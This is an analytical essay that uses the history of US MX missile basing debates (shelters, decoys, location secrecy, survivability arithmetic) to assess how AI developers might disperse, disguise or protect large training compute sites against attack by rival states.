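# Nuclear missile basing debates as a guide to dispersing AI compute

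## Why missile basing became a problem, and why AI compute now raises a similar one

A basing mode is the way a country houses, moves and protects its missiles. From the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, the United States searched for a basing mode that would let a usable number of its land-based nuclear missiles survive a surprise attack. Planners considered burying the missiles deep, crowding them together, shuttling them among thousands of shelters, and carrying them on trains, trucks, ships, aircraft and airships, but the Air Force built almost none of these systems.

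Large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) now raise a similar question. Much of the computing power, or compute, that produces the most capable AI systems sits in a few fixed, costly and easily found sites, and a hostile state might gain by destroying them. Their owners could harden the sites, defend them, disguise what they do or spread the work across more sites. Missile planners estimated the costs of versions of all these measures and argued over them, so their record is useful, though missiles and data centers differ enough that some of the lessons may not apply.

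### Silos, accuracy and the first strike

The basing debates concerned the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can reach another continent in about 30 minutes. In 1979 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs (1,000 Minutemen and 54 Titans), each in an underground shaft of reinforced concrete called a silo. They formed one leg of the "triad" of nuclear forces, alongside missile-carrying submarines and long-range bombers, and carried about a quarter of the country's 9,200 warheads and bombs. These figures come from *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Soule and Davison credited ICBMs with high accuracy, short flight times and reliable two-way communications, a combination that neither submarines nor bombers offered.

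A silo protects its missile by its hardness, which is the blast pressure it can withstand. A distant nuclear explosion will wreck an aircraft or an ordinary truck, but only a very close one will disable a Minuteman silo, as the Department of Defense (1980) explained in *ICBM Basing Options*, a public summary of thirty basing concepts. Silos gave enough protection while Soviet missiles tended to miss by a wide margin. But during the 1970s, Soviet engineers improved their missiles' guidance and fitted them with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target.

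Multiple-warhead missiles then changed the arithmetic of an attack. Planners assumed that an attacker would send two warheads at each silo, because some would fail. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and ends up worse off. A missile with ten warheads can cover five silos. Hitting all 1,054 American silos twice takes 2,108 warheads, or 211 such missiles. SALT II, the arms treaty the two countries signed in June 1979, set a ceiling on missiles. Soule and Davison estimated that if the Soviet Union kept to that ceiling and did not try to fit more warheads on each missile, its multiple-warhead force would hold as many as 5,928 warheads. The attack would use roughly a third of them. With a new ten-warhead missile, the Soviet Union could have reached 8,200 warheads without breaking the treaty. Soule and Davison expected that by the early to mid-1980s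 it would be able to destroy more than 90 percent of the American land-based force in this way.

Planners also considered the price to attack, which is the number of warheads an attacker uses for each warhead it destroys. Below 1, the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses. With two warheads aimed at each missile, the ratio for the 1979 force was close to 1, since its 1,054 missiles carried about 2,150 warheads. But the Air Force wanted a new, larger and more accurate missile, the MX (for "missile, experimental", later named Peacekeeper), with ten warheads. In an ordinary silo, two attacking warheads could destroy all ten, a ratio of 0.2, so putting more warheads in each silo made it a better target. The Department of Defense therefore wanted a basing mode that would force an attacker to use more warheads than it destroyed.

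All this was meant to guard against a first strike, an attack intended to destroy an opponent's forces before they can be used. Even some supporters of the MX thought the chance of one was remote. In a televised debate in Salt Lake City, Bill Moyers Journal's *The MX Debate* (1980), the former arms-control official John Lehman said he did not believe anybody in the Kremlin planned such an attack. He worried about the political leverage that the capability would bring. *The MX Basing Debate* (Medalia, 1981), a briefing for Congress, gave technical reasons for doubt. The first explosions could destroy or deflect the warheads behind them, an effect known as fratricide. Hundreds of launches would have to follow a schedule nobody could rehearse, and the United States might fire its own missiles while the Soviet ones were still in flight. The argument for worrying anyway was that Soviet leaders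 in a deep crisis might see a limited attack as their least bad option, and that what mattered was their estimate of the odds.

Firing on warning was also dangerous, because it left at most half an hour to decide and American warning systems produced false alarms in November 1979 and June 1980. The 90 percent figure is best read as a calculation about weapons, made under assumptions that favored the attacker. The United States took it seriously enough to search for a new basing mode. The main decisions were as follows.

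- 1966–67: The Pentagon's STRAT-X study reviews future nuclear weapons and how to base them. Sevin (2019), in *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, traces the MX back to it.
- 7 September 1979: President Carter announces that 200 MX missiles will move among shelters, 23 for each missile, at a projected $33 billion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume IV*.
- 2 October 1981: Reagan (1981) cancels the shelters, arguing that the Soviet Union could add missiles more quickly than the United States could add shelters, and just as cheaply.
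- 22 November 1982: Reagan (1982) proposes the "dense pack", 100 MX missiles in very hard silos set close together near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The plan does not survive.
- 1983: The Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel, recommends placing 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and designing a small single-warhead missile, which became known as Midgetman.
- 1986: The Air Force begins to put MX missiles in Minuteman silos. It deploys 50.
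- 27 September 1991: Bush (1991) ends the mobile MX, which was to travel by rail, and the mobile part of the Midgetman program.
- 28 January 1992: Bush (1992), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cancels Midgetman altogether.

The country therefore put its most valuable land-based missile in the kind of silo whose vulnerability had started the search for alternatives. According to Sevin, this happened because the Scowcroft Commission separated the problem of deploying the new missile from that of silo vulnerability, so the missile could go ahead before the second was solved. The silos remained vulnerable. In his 1991 speech, Bush still described multiple-warhead ICBMs in fixed silos as the most unstable part of both arsenals, and he proposed eliminating them by agreement with Moscow.

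### Training runs, compute sites and reasons to attack them

Developers create current AI models through training runs. In a training run, many thousands of specialized chips adjust one model using a large body of data, often running continuously for weeks or months. A compute site is the data center or campus that holds the chips and their power, cooling and network connections. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, so they can restart the run after a fault.

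Developers keep training chips close together because each chip handles a share of the calculation, and the chips must keep pooling their results for the model to stay consistent. Long distances and limited bandwidth slow the pooling and leave expensive chips idle. Developers can split a run across several sites using an inter-site link, a long-distance network connection that keeps the parts in step, but packing the chips together is simpler. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, described training clusters of over 100,000 chips and expected a single run to need up to a gigawatt of power soon, about fifty times the demand of a conventional 20-megawatt data center. The largest projects also cluster in a few rural places because energy is cheap there. Vogt and Kollars listed an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in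 Montana and a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah, one of the two states that were to host Carter's missile shelters.

In missile-basing terms, such a campus is a single aim point, a place an attacker must hit separately to be sure of destroying whatever may be there. Like a silo holding a ten-warhead missile, it concentrates a great deal of value at one target.

States have at least two reasons to attack data centers. One is coercion. A data center is large, fixed and dependent on outside power and water, and damage to it affects every organization that relies on it. The Amazon sites in the Gulf that Iran struck in 2026, for example, served banks and payment platforms. The other reason is to prevent a rival from finishing a model that could shift the balance of power. Dispersal should help more against a preventive attack, because the attacker has to stop the project at every site.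 It may do little against coercion, because almost any site will serve as a target and adding sites gives the attacker more to choose from.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence based on preventive attack. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower refrained from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate AI alone must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, through espionage, covert interference, open cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. Rivals have a motive to do so because the state might lose control of its AI, or might keep control and use the AI against them. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that MAIM already describes relations between the leading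 AI powers, but other analysts dispute this.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses as a model for agreements against fortifying AI projects. The two parallels are hard to reconcile. Mutual destruction depended on weapons surviving an attack while cities remained vulnerable, and in MAIM the data center takes the place of the city. Missile planners would have tried to protect the data centers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay exposed. Neither they nor Vogt and Kollars develop the comparison with missile basing very far. Hendrycks and colleagues' chapter on deterrence considers and rejects burying data centers but leaves out shelters, decoys and the cost of adding targets. Vogt and Kollars treat the big campuses as strategic targets without drawing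 on the history of missile basing.

Missiles deter an attack because those that survive it can retaliate. Surviving chips can't retaliate, but they allow training to resume, from a checkpoint if a copy exists elsewhere, so the attacker gains time. If a few months decided the race, a strike could be worth making even if it destroyed far less than 90 percent of a country's compute.

### Five tests for a basing mode

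The Department of Defense graded its thirty concepts on eleven criteria. *MX Missile Basing* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981), another study for Congress, used eleven of its own. It found five basing modes that looked feasible, all with serious drawbacks, and concluded that the choice among them depended largely on how much weight one gave to each criterion. Five concerns recur in these arguments: survivability, cost, command, visibility for arms control, and local acceptance, which the official lists usually put under environmental or regional impact. The same five concerns apply to every measure for protecting compute.

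Survivability is the share of a force, or of a training capability, that is expected to remain usable after an attack. The Department of Defense asked whether a basing mode would survive not only the attack the Soviet Union could mount at the time, but also the weapons it was likely to build in response. For compute, the measure must also include recovery time, because a project that can restart only after a year may have lost most of its value.

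Soule and Davison found that the shelter scheme's cost rose with the number of Soviet warheads, because the United States would have to keep adding shelters to stay ahead. The useful measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of offsetting one more attacking weapon divided by the attacker's cost of adding that weapon. AI chips are expensive, and a second site full of them costs far more than a second desert shelter, which is an early reason to doubt that the missile figures apply to AI compute.

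Command covers the communication links that a surviving force needs to act. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, starts from the point that missiles are useless after an attack if the means to command them are gone. The equivalent for dispersed AI training is the link between sites, which must carry far more data. A launch order can be a very short message sent once, while sites that share a training run must exchange large amounts of data throughout.

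Hiding missiles made arms-control agreements harder to verify. When the White House chose the full-scale MX in June 1979, its spokesman promised basing that was "both survivable and verifiable" (Granum 1979, *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision*). The Soviets had to be able to count the missiles by satellite without learning which shelters held them. A rival watching a dispersed AI project would want to know what the chips are computing, which is harder to see from above, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections for that purpose.

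Missile basing also placed a burden on the people who lived nearby. "It puts an awful burden on someone wherever it's located," a man in Salt Lake City told Moyers's program in 1980. Representative Les Aspin, a leading voice in Congress on defense, thought the real obstacle had been politics. He said there had never been a problem finding technical solutions to ICBM vulnerability, in remarks that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On* quoted in 1989. Data centers also burden the places that host them. Vogt and Kollars, for example, put water use at up to five million gallons a day for some of the larger ones. Spreading a training project over more sites means getting consent from more communities.

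## The MX racetrack: hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

In September 1979, President Carter announced a scheme called multiple protective shelters (MPS). The Air Force would build 4,600 concrete shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah, place 200 MX missiles in them, and keep secret which shelters held missiles. To be sure of destroying every missile, the Soviet Union would have to attack all 4,600 shelters. Each shelter had to withstand an explosion at the neighboring shelter, but not a direct hit, so that one warhead could not destroy two shelters.

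### How a missile changed shelters

Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the design after a year of full-scale development. According to GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), each shelter was a concrete tube 171 feet long and 14½ feet across, under five feet of earth. Shelters would be about 6,000 feet apart on average, a little over a mile. The clusters would be scattered across about 48,000 square miles, roughly the size of Pennsylvania, but fences would close off only 33 square miles.

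A vehicle called the transporter moved the missile. It was 201 feet long and more than 31 feet high and weighed 1.6 million pounds loaded, so it could travel only on specially built roads. The missile sat on a separate launcher, which stayed with it inside the shelter. To fire, the launcher would move partly out of the shelter, tilt the missile upright and eject it with gas pressure.

The Air Force expected to move each missile about every six months. According to *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), whenever the transporter stopped at one shelter in a cluster, it would have to stop at all 23, because skipping any would give the Soviets a clue to the missile's location. At each stop it would leave the missile and take a dummy, take the missile and leave a dummy, or swap one dummy for another. All three exchanges would have to look the same from outside.

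The dummies, which the Air Force called mass simulators, were arches of steel and concrete. Each weighed 500,000 pounds, as much as the missile and its launcher, and had to imitate the missile's other signatures, meaning anything else a sensor could detect. A simulator sat in every shelter without a missile, and another rode in the transporter when the missile did not, making 23 dummies for each real missile.

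The Air Force also planned for leaks. It could reshuffle all 200 missiles in about nine hours if a crisis was building or it suspected the Soviets had located some of them. Nine hours was far too long once an attack had begun, but a missile already on the road could dash to a shelter within the flight time of the incoming warheads. Reshuffling would make a spy's report out of date, but it would not help against a sensor that could tell a missile from a simulator, because the sensor could find the missile again.

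### From buried trench to straight road

The Air Force considered several other designs first. In 1976 it still planned to put the first MX missiles in fixed silos, and Congress stopped it by cutting off the money, according to *Insuring Survivability*, a 1980 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One early alternative was to have vehicles carry the missiles around at random, with no shelters. The missiles' survival would have depended entirely on location uncertainty, which means that the attacker doesn't know where the real target is. Soule and Davison set out the objections. If the vehicles stayed within military bases, the Soviets could blanket the bases with explosions. If they used public roads or railways, people would probably refuse to accept the risk of accidents, and terrorists would have an easier target. Hard shelters let the Air Force keep the missiles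 in a limited area and move them rarely.

One early shelter design was the buried trench, in which missiles would move out of sight through tunnels between hardened sections. The Air Force built a prototype, but studies in 1978 favored vertical shelters, which resembled ordinary silos, with large trucks carrying the missiles between them. This was the cheapest version, at about $30 billion for 200 missiles and 4,500 shelters, compared with $32 billion for buried trenches. Analysts were also most confident that it would protect the missiles from blast and shock. However, Soviet satellites might not be able to count the missiles, which was a problem for arms control.

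In the spring of 1979 the administration turned to an open-trench design. Trains would carry 200 missiles along the bottoms of 200 trenches, past 8,800 shelters, under roofs that crews could remove so that satellites could see inside. The trains might also have been able to move quickly on warning of an attack. The $36 billion cost estimate for this version came from a two-week study. By September Carter had settled on horizontal shelters along closed loops of road, which gave the scheme its nickname, the racetrack.

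In the racetrack version, a single vehicle would carry the missile, raise it and fire it, and on warning could dash from one shelter to another. The *Acronyms and Glossary* to the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) MX study calls this vehicle a transporter-erector-launcher. In April 1980 the Defense Department split it into a transporter and a launcher, gave up the dash, made the shelters smaller and added the simulators to its planned purchases. A month later it replaced the loops with straight roads. Without the dash, there was little need for a loop. GAO found that the smaller shelters and shorter roads saved construction money, but that the cost of the simulators used up the savings.

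The straight-road layout also left room for more shelters. The minimum distance between shelters fell from 7,000 to 5,000 feet, so each cluster could hold 11 or 12 more, bringing the total across all clusters to as many as 6,900. The tighter spacing would work only if the Soviets added smaller warheads, since a large one might destroy two shelters at once.

These changes made the system more vulnerable to a leak of missile locations. A missile that could race to another shelter on warning might survive even if the Soviets had known where it was an hour earlier. After April 1980, a missile in its shelter would have to stay there, so its survival depended more on the simulators.

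### How many warheads would survive

Soule and Davison explained the basic arithmetic with a simple case. If the Soviets could destroy half the shelters without knowing which ones held missiles, they would on average destroy half the missiles. A short formula extends this to other cases. Let S be the number of shelters, A the number of attacking warheads, and p the kill probability, the chance that one attacking warhead destroys the shelter it is aimed at. If the attacker sends at most one warhead to each shelter, it destroys a fraction p × A/S of the shelters and, on average, the same fraction of the missiles. Therefore:

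surviving warheads = missiles × warheads per missile × (1 − p × A/S)

Suppose 200 missiles with ten warheads each are hidden among 4,600 shelters, and an attacker fires 3,000 warheads with a kill probability of 0.8. The attack destroys 0.8 × 3,000/4,600, or about 52 percent, of the shelters. On average, about 957 of the 2,000 hidden warheads survive. With 200 separate clusters, the number of surviving missiles would seldom differ from the average by more than about 15.

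If the attacker knows where the missiles are, the 4,400 empty shelters give no protection. The attacker can ignore them and send two warheads to each of the other 200. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The attacker uses 400 warheads instead of 3,000, and about 80 American warheads survive.

The table adds two intermediate cases with the same missiles and kill probability. In one, the attacker can rule out 11 of the 23 shelters in every cluster. In the other, the missiles' locations stay secret, but the attacker has 7,000 warheads and can hit some shelters twice. The last column gives the price to attack.

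| Case | Attacking warheads | Shelters to cover | MX warheads surviving | Price to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret holds | 3,000 | 4,600 | 957 | 2.9 |
| Attacker rules out 11 shelters per cluster | 3,000 | 2,400 | 320 | 1.8 |
| Secret holds, larger attack | 7,000 | 4,600 | 233 | 4.0 |
| Attacker knows every location | 400 | 200 | 80 | 0.2 |

A larger Soviet force would destroy most of the missiles, but it would use four warheads for each one it destroyed. If the Soviets knew exactly which shelters held missiles, that ratio would fall to 0.2, the same as for an MX in an ordinary silo. Even a partial leak that let an attacker rule out about half the shelters would cut the number of surviving missiles by two-thirds.

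Each added shelter protects more once the shelters outnumber the attacking warheads. The Air Force planned on about 2,700 accurate Soviet warheads being available to attack the MX if the SALT II limits held, and OTA gave each an 85 percent chance of destroying its target. Suppose the Air Force built one missile for every 23 shelters. With 1,350 shelters, the Soviets could hit each one twice, and about one missile would survive. With 2,700, they could hit each one once, and about 18 would survive. With 4,600, about 100 would survive, carrying the roughly 1,000 warheads that the United States wanted to have left. Beyond 2,700 shelters, the attacker has no warheads to spare, so each new cluster of 23 adds a whole surviving missile. Soule and Davison called the system "indivisible" because Congress could not cut the shelters by half and expect to keep half the protection.

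### Keeping the location secret

The Air Force called this part of the work "preservation of location uncertainty" and had a separate program for it. Medalia listed the signals that could reveal a missile even inside a shelter: acoustic, chemical, magnetic, nuclear, seismic and thermal signals, as well as its communications. The simulators had to match the missile on all of them, both in the shelter and on the road, because the Soviets needed to find only one difference using satellites or ground sensors. Anyone trying to hide a training run among idle data centers would face the same disadvantage.

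OTA considered hiding the missiles so demanding that it called the task "the equivalent of a new technology", a phrase Medalia quoted. GAO left the technical questions to OTA, but wrote that location uncertainty did more than any other factor to determine whether the system would survive. It also found that in late 1980 the Air Force had not decided how to remove the remaining differences between a loaded launcher and a simulator, and that the launcher itself might need changes.

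GAO's own doubts concerned the land. The Air Force had promised to fence only the ground right around each shelter and leave the rest open to the public. A foreign agent could walk or drive up to a fence like any rancher or prospector and plant a sensor beyond it. The Air Force planned to watch the region with radar and patrols, but existing law might not allow its guards to search for and seize such devices. The Air Force was considering a ban on sensing devices, with an exception for genuine mineral exploration, and legal control of a strip 150 feet wide around each shelter and on either side of the cluster roads. GAO pointed out that some of these measures could look like limits on public access, and it wanted Congress to know about them before handing over the land.

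The need for secrecy had already influenced the choice of region. The Air Force preferred Nevada and Utah partly because few people lived there. It ruled out land within 200 nautical miles of a foreign border, partly to hinder the use of sensors from across the border.

Some critics accepted that the secret would hold at first. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought it could last through the 1980s but told a congressional seminar, "I have concerns about 20 or 25 years from now." The full system would not be ready until 1989, so for most of its life it would have to be hidden from sensors that nobody had yet built. The United States also might not find out if the secret got out.

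Supporters replied that the Soviets could not be sure they had found every missile either, and would be risking their survival as a nation if they attacked and were wrong. The Air Force would also keep a team of experts trying to locate its own missiles, as the Navy did for its missile submarines. The team would have more information than the Soviets could expect to get, and the Air Force would correct any weaknesses the team found.

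The first of these replies is weaker than it looks, because the attacker did not have to trust its intelligence completely. Suppose the Soviets had a list of 200 suspected shelters and 90% of it was correct. They could send two warheads to each shelter on the list and spread the other 2,600 of their 3,000 across the other shelters. With a kill probability of 0.8, fewer than 180 American warheads would survive, compared with 957 if the Soviets had no list. A cautious Soviet leader might still have refused to act on such a list, but then that caution would have protected the missiles, as it already did those in ordinary silos.

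### The argument over whether to build it

The main argument for the shelters was that attacking them would deplete the Soviet missile force. Medalia compared the whole American land-based force with and without the shelters, counting one attacking warhead for each target. Without them, 1,052 Soviet warheads could destroy most of a force that carried 2,152 warheads. With the MX in its shelters and the remaining older missiles in their silos, the American force would carry 3,552 warheads, and attacking it would take 5,452 Soviet warheads. One estimate put the number of warheads on the Soviet Union's multiple-warhead ICBMs at 4,216 in January 1981. An attack would therefore have used up most of the Soviet land-based force, while the United States kept its larger number of weapons on submarines and bombers.

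Soule and Davison saw some value in the shelters even if the Soviets could destroy them all, because a warhead aimed at a shelter could not be used against an American city or in a barrage around a bomber base, which might destroy aircraft as they took off. Supporters also expected the MX to threaten Soviet silos and so push Moscow to spend money on protecting its own missiles instead of on other forces. They thought this pressure might also make the Soviets more willing to accept limits on both sides.

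Critics asked how anyone would know when there were enough shelters. The Soviets could count American shelters by satellite and knew exactly how many warheads they had. The United States could only estimate the Soviet total, and the shelter scheme gave the Soviets a reason to keep that estimate wrong. Neither SALT agreement prevented them from stockpiling extra missiles, which they might find a way to launch without silos. They could also divide the payload of an existing missile among more, smaller warheads. They had tested their largest missile, the SS-18, with ten. If tests showed that it could carry 20, the Air Force would need far more shelters or a missile defense.

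OTA estimated that without the SALT II limits, the Soviets could have 7,000 warheads to use against the shelters in 1990 and 12,000 in 1995. To keep 100 missiles safe, the United States would need 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990, and 550 missiles and 12,500 shelters by 1995. With a kill probability of 0.85, the survival formula gives the same result for 1990, since 360 × (1 − 0.85 × 7,000/8,250) is about 100. GAO found from the Air Force's own projections that 4,600 shelters might be too few even with the treaty limits in force.

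The Defense Department answered that it could match any Soviet increase, because a shelter would cost no more than the warhead needed to destroy it. GAO noted that the department had not checked whether it could do so in time. Matching a large increase by 1989 could require land for another 4,600 shelters and a rise in construction from 1,150 shelters a year to 2,000. OTA warned more definitely that the United States could not build 4,600 shelters, discover that they were too few and then expand, unless it was willing to wait until the mid-1990s for a force that could survive. Planners therefore had to choose the right number of shelters several years before they could know how large the Soviet threat would be.

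Another objection was that the scheme suited Soviet strengths. About three-quarters of the Soviet Union's deliverable strategic weapons were on ICBMs, which were good at destroying fixed targets, and the shelters would add thousands of those targets. If both countries built shelters, the Soviets had more empty land, could close large areas to the public and faced no comparable environmental restrictions. American negotiators would also need limits on Soviet warheads to keep their own shelters useful, so Moscow could demand concessions in return. Supporters replied that the Soviets would see no gain in adding warheads if the Americans could always add shelters, but that depended on Congress continuing to pay for them and western states agreeing to take them.

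The Office of Technology Assessment included the shelters among its five feasible basing modes, as The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* reported. But it did not expect any basing mode to make the MX survivable much before the end of the 1980s. Its support for the shelters also depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret and forecasting the Soviet force correctly, both of which it thought would be hard.

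By then the scheme was losing political support. In March 1981 Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed a panel to reconsider the basing options, which the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* later called an ominous sign for the missile's supporters. By September the leading option was a smaller version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, which would cost less and disturb less land. But 1,000 was well below the number at which shelters begin to help. With the 2,700 warheads in the Air Force's planning figure, the Soviets could send two to every shelter and have 700 left. Medalia calculated that about two missiles would survive, at a cost of $14.5 billion apiece, and that the 900 empty shelters would add nothing.

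Supporters of the smaller version called it a first step that would get the missile into service, give the Air Force practice in keeping the missiles' locations secret, and leave room to add shelters or a missile defense later. Critics pointed to OTA's warning about late expansion. They also thought that building only 1,000 shelters would signal to Moscow that the United States would not stay in a race between American shelters and Soviet warheads. Medalia's study is dated 28 September 1981, four days before Reagan cancelled the shelters altogether.

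## Decoy and surplus data centers

For the MX shelter scheme to work, an empty shelter had to cost much less than the missile it protected and look the same as an occupied one. Estimates from 1979 put a shelter at about $3 million, including its share of the roads and other works, and a missile at about $17 million. The Air Force relied on its simulators to make the shelters look alike.

Decoys are more expensive for data centers than for missiles, relative to what they hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group tracks large AI sites, puts the capital cost at $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. An empty data center therefore costs nearly half as much as the equipment it could hold, while an MX shelter cost less than a fifth as much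 as a missile. At Carter's ratio of 22 empty places for each full one, hiding one gigawatt of equipment would take $264 billion of empty data centers.

### What outsiders can see

Like the MX, a large data center has many signatures that could reveal it: construction work, power lines, cooling equipment, waste heat, water use, chip deliveries, permits and company filings.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news story, company announcement or social media post, then studies it in commercial satellite images. The combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Because backup generators usually burn diesel, the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Power companies also publish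 information. In Memphis, the city utility released a satellite image marking the substations for xAI's Colossus site and later announced how much power it was supplying, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the database focuses on the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many sites under 100 megawatts could together make up a significant share.

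Once the group's analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from the type, number and size of its cooling units. They expect the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. At one Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But the method once gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment.

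Chips generate records before they reach a data center. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate which countries the chips end up in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Knowing the owner doesn't show which building the chips are in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers of other specialized components also hold records that could expose a site.

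Smaller data centers are easier to hide because they look much more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance). They think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they can't rule it out. The largest sites are far bigger than that. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest in the world, and Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, has only 7 percent of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

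The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about satellites. Its study found that they work well for tracking construction at a known site but poorly for finding an undisclosed one. For now, companies publicize their sites freely and sometimes announce progress prematurely. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, although images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. A company that wanted to hide a large site would have to give up this kind of publicity, and satellite images, permits or the power company could still reveal the site.

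### Empty shells and underfilled sites

An empty shell would need the cooling units, generators and substation that analysts look for, so its owner would still spend most of the $12 billion per gigawatt. It would also have to look operational, which outsiders can monitor closely. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), analysts did not count one building as fully operational in March 2026 because they saw no water vapor above the cooling towers and a crane still stood over the roof. They counted it in May because images showed fans moving and cars parked in front.

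Infrared images would make an idle building even easier to spot. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since its chips run and need cooling constantly. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. A shell might confuse an attacker during construction, but probably not for long afterwards.

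A surplus site that has power and a few chips would be more convincing, because nobody can count racks from above. For Horinger, Epoch AI had to rely on a reported figure that about 76 percent of the racks in the area were occupied. But to look full, a site with mostly empty racks would have to draw power and shed heat for no useful purpose. A gigawatt drawn all year comes to about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost some $440 million at five cents each, a small sum compared with $26 billion of chips. The grid connection is scarcer, since getting one can take years in parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A company that had waited that long for a gigawatt would give up a lot by leaving the racks empty.

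Surplus sites make more sense as spares than as decoys. The largest data centers now take just under two years to go from empty land to operation. A project that lost its main site could skip most of that wait if a powered building were already standing, though it would still need to find replacement chips.

### Hiding the workload

A company could instead fill every site with chips and use them all. Most sites would serve users, for example by answering chatbot queries, and any of several could take over training. An attacker could locate every building and estimate the number of chips in each without learning which one held the decisive training run. The company would need no equivalent of the MX simulators, because the other sites would be real data centers.

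Satellites are little help here. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can even be used to tell AI data centers from other kinds. But training leaves a trace in a site's electricity use. The chips slow down about once a second to pool their results, which gives their power draw a regular rhythm that is normally absent when they serve users. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a data center's supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from a single real chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Both methods need equipment at the site, so they would work for an inspector but not for a distant rival.

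The value of each kind of extra site depends heavily on whether the attacker knows where the training run is. Suppose a project is training on one gigawatt of chips and builds nine more one-gigawatt sites, and an attacker can disable any three of the ten. An attacker that has to guess has a 30 percent chance of hitting the run, while one that knows the location will hit that site and two others. The table shows how many chips survive, measured by the power they use.

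| Nine extra sites | Capital cost | Average surviving chips if the attacker guesses | Surviving chips if the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shells | $108 billion | 0.7 GW | None |
| Sites one-tenth full | $131 billion | 1.3 GW | 0.7 GW |
| Full sites serving users | $342 billion | 7 GW | 7 GW |

Once the attacker learns the secret, the shells are as useless as the 4,400 empty MX shelters would have been. The underfilled sites keep 0.7 gigawatts, but it is split across seven places and so is of little use for a single large run. With full sites, the attacker still interrupts the run, but the project can restart it from a checkpoint on the remaining seven gigawatts. Most of the protection in the last row therefore comes from owning more chips, and the deception only improves the chance that the current run continues undisturbed.

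The full sites cost three times as much as the shells, but they also earn money, and a large AI company might build them anyway. Using them for deception would add to the cost, because each site would need enough chips in one place, with fast enough connections between them, to take over a training run. Brookings notes that serving models works better close to users, while training can go almost anywhere. A company that wanted every site to do both might therefore have to pay more for power or accept slower service.

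After an attack, the company would have to find computing capacity for the interrupted training run. It could divert a serving site to training, but users would lose that capacity for weeks or months. Or it could hold a full site in reserve, with $26 billion of chips idle. If chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle would waste about $100 million a week. Running low-priority work on the reserve site would recover some of that money.

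### How long the secret would last

Some missile designers had given up on deception by the time Reagan cancelled the shelters. The Boeing engineer James Wooster worked on plans to put missiles in deep tunnels. He told other specialists in a talk, *Deep Basing Concept (Horizontal Egress)*, that "deception is not a very viable approach," citing cost and public acceptability among the reasons. His team assumed that an attacker would know where everything underground was.

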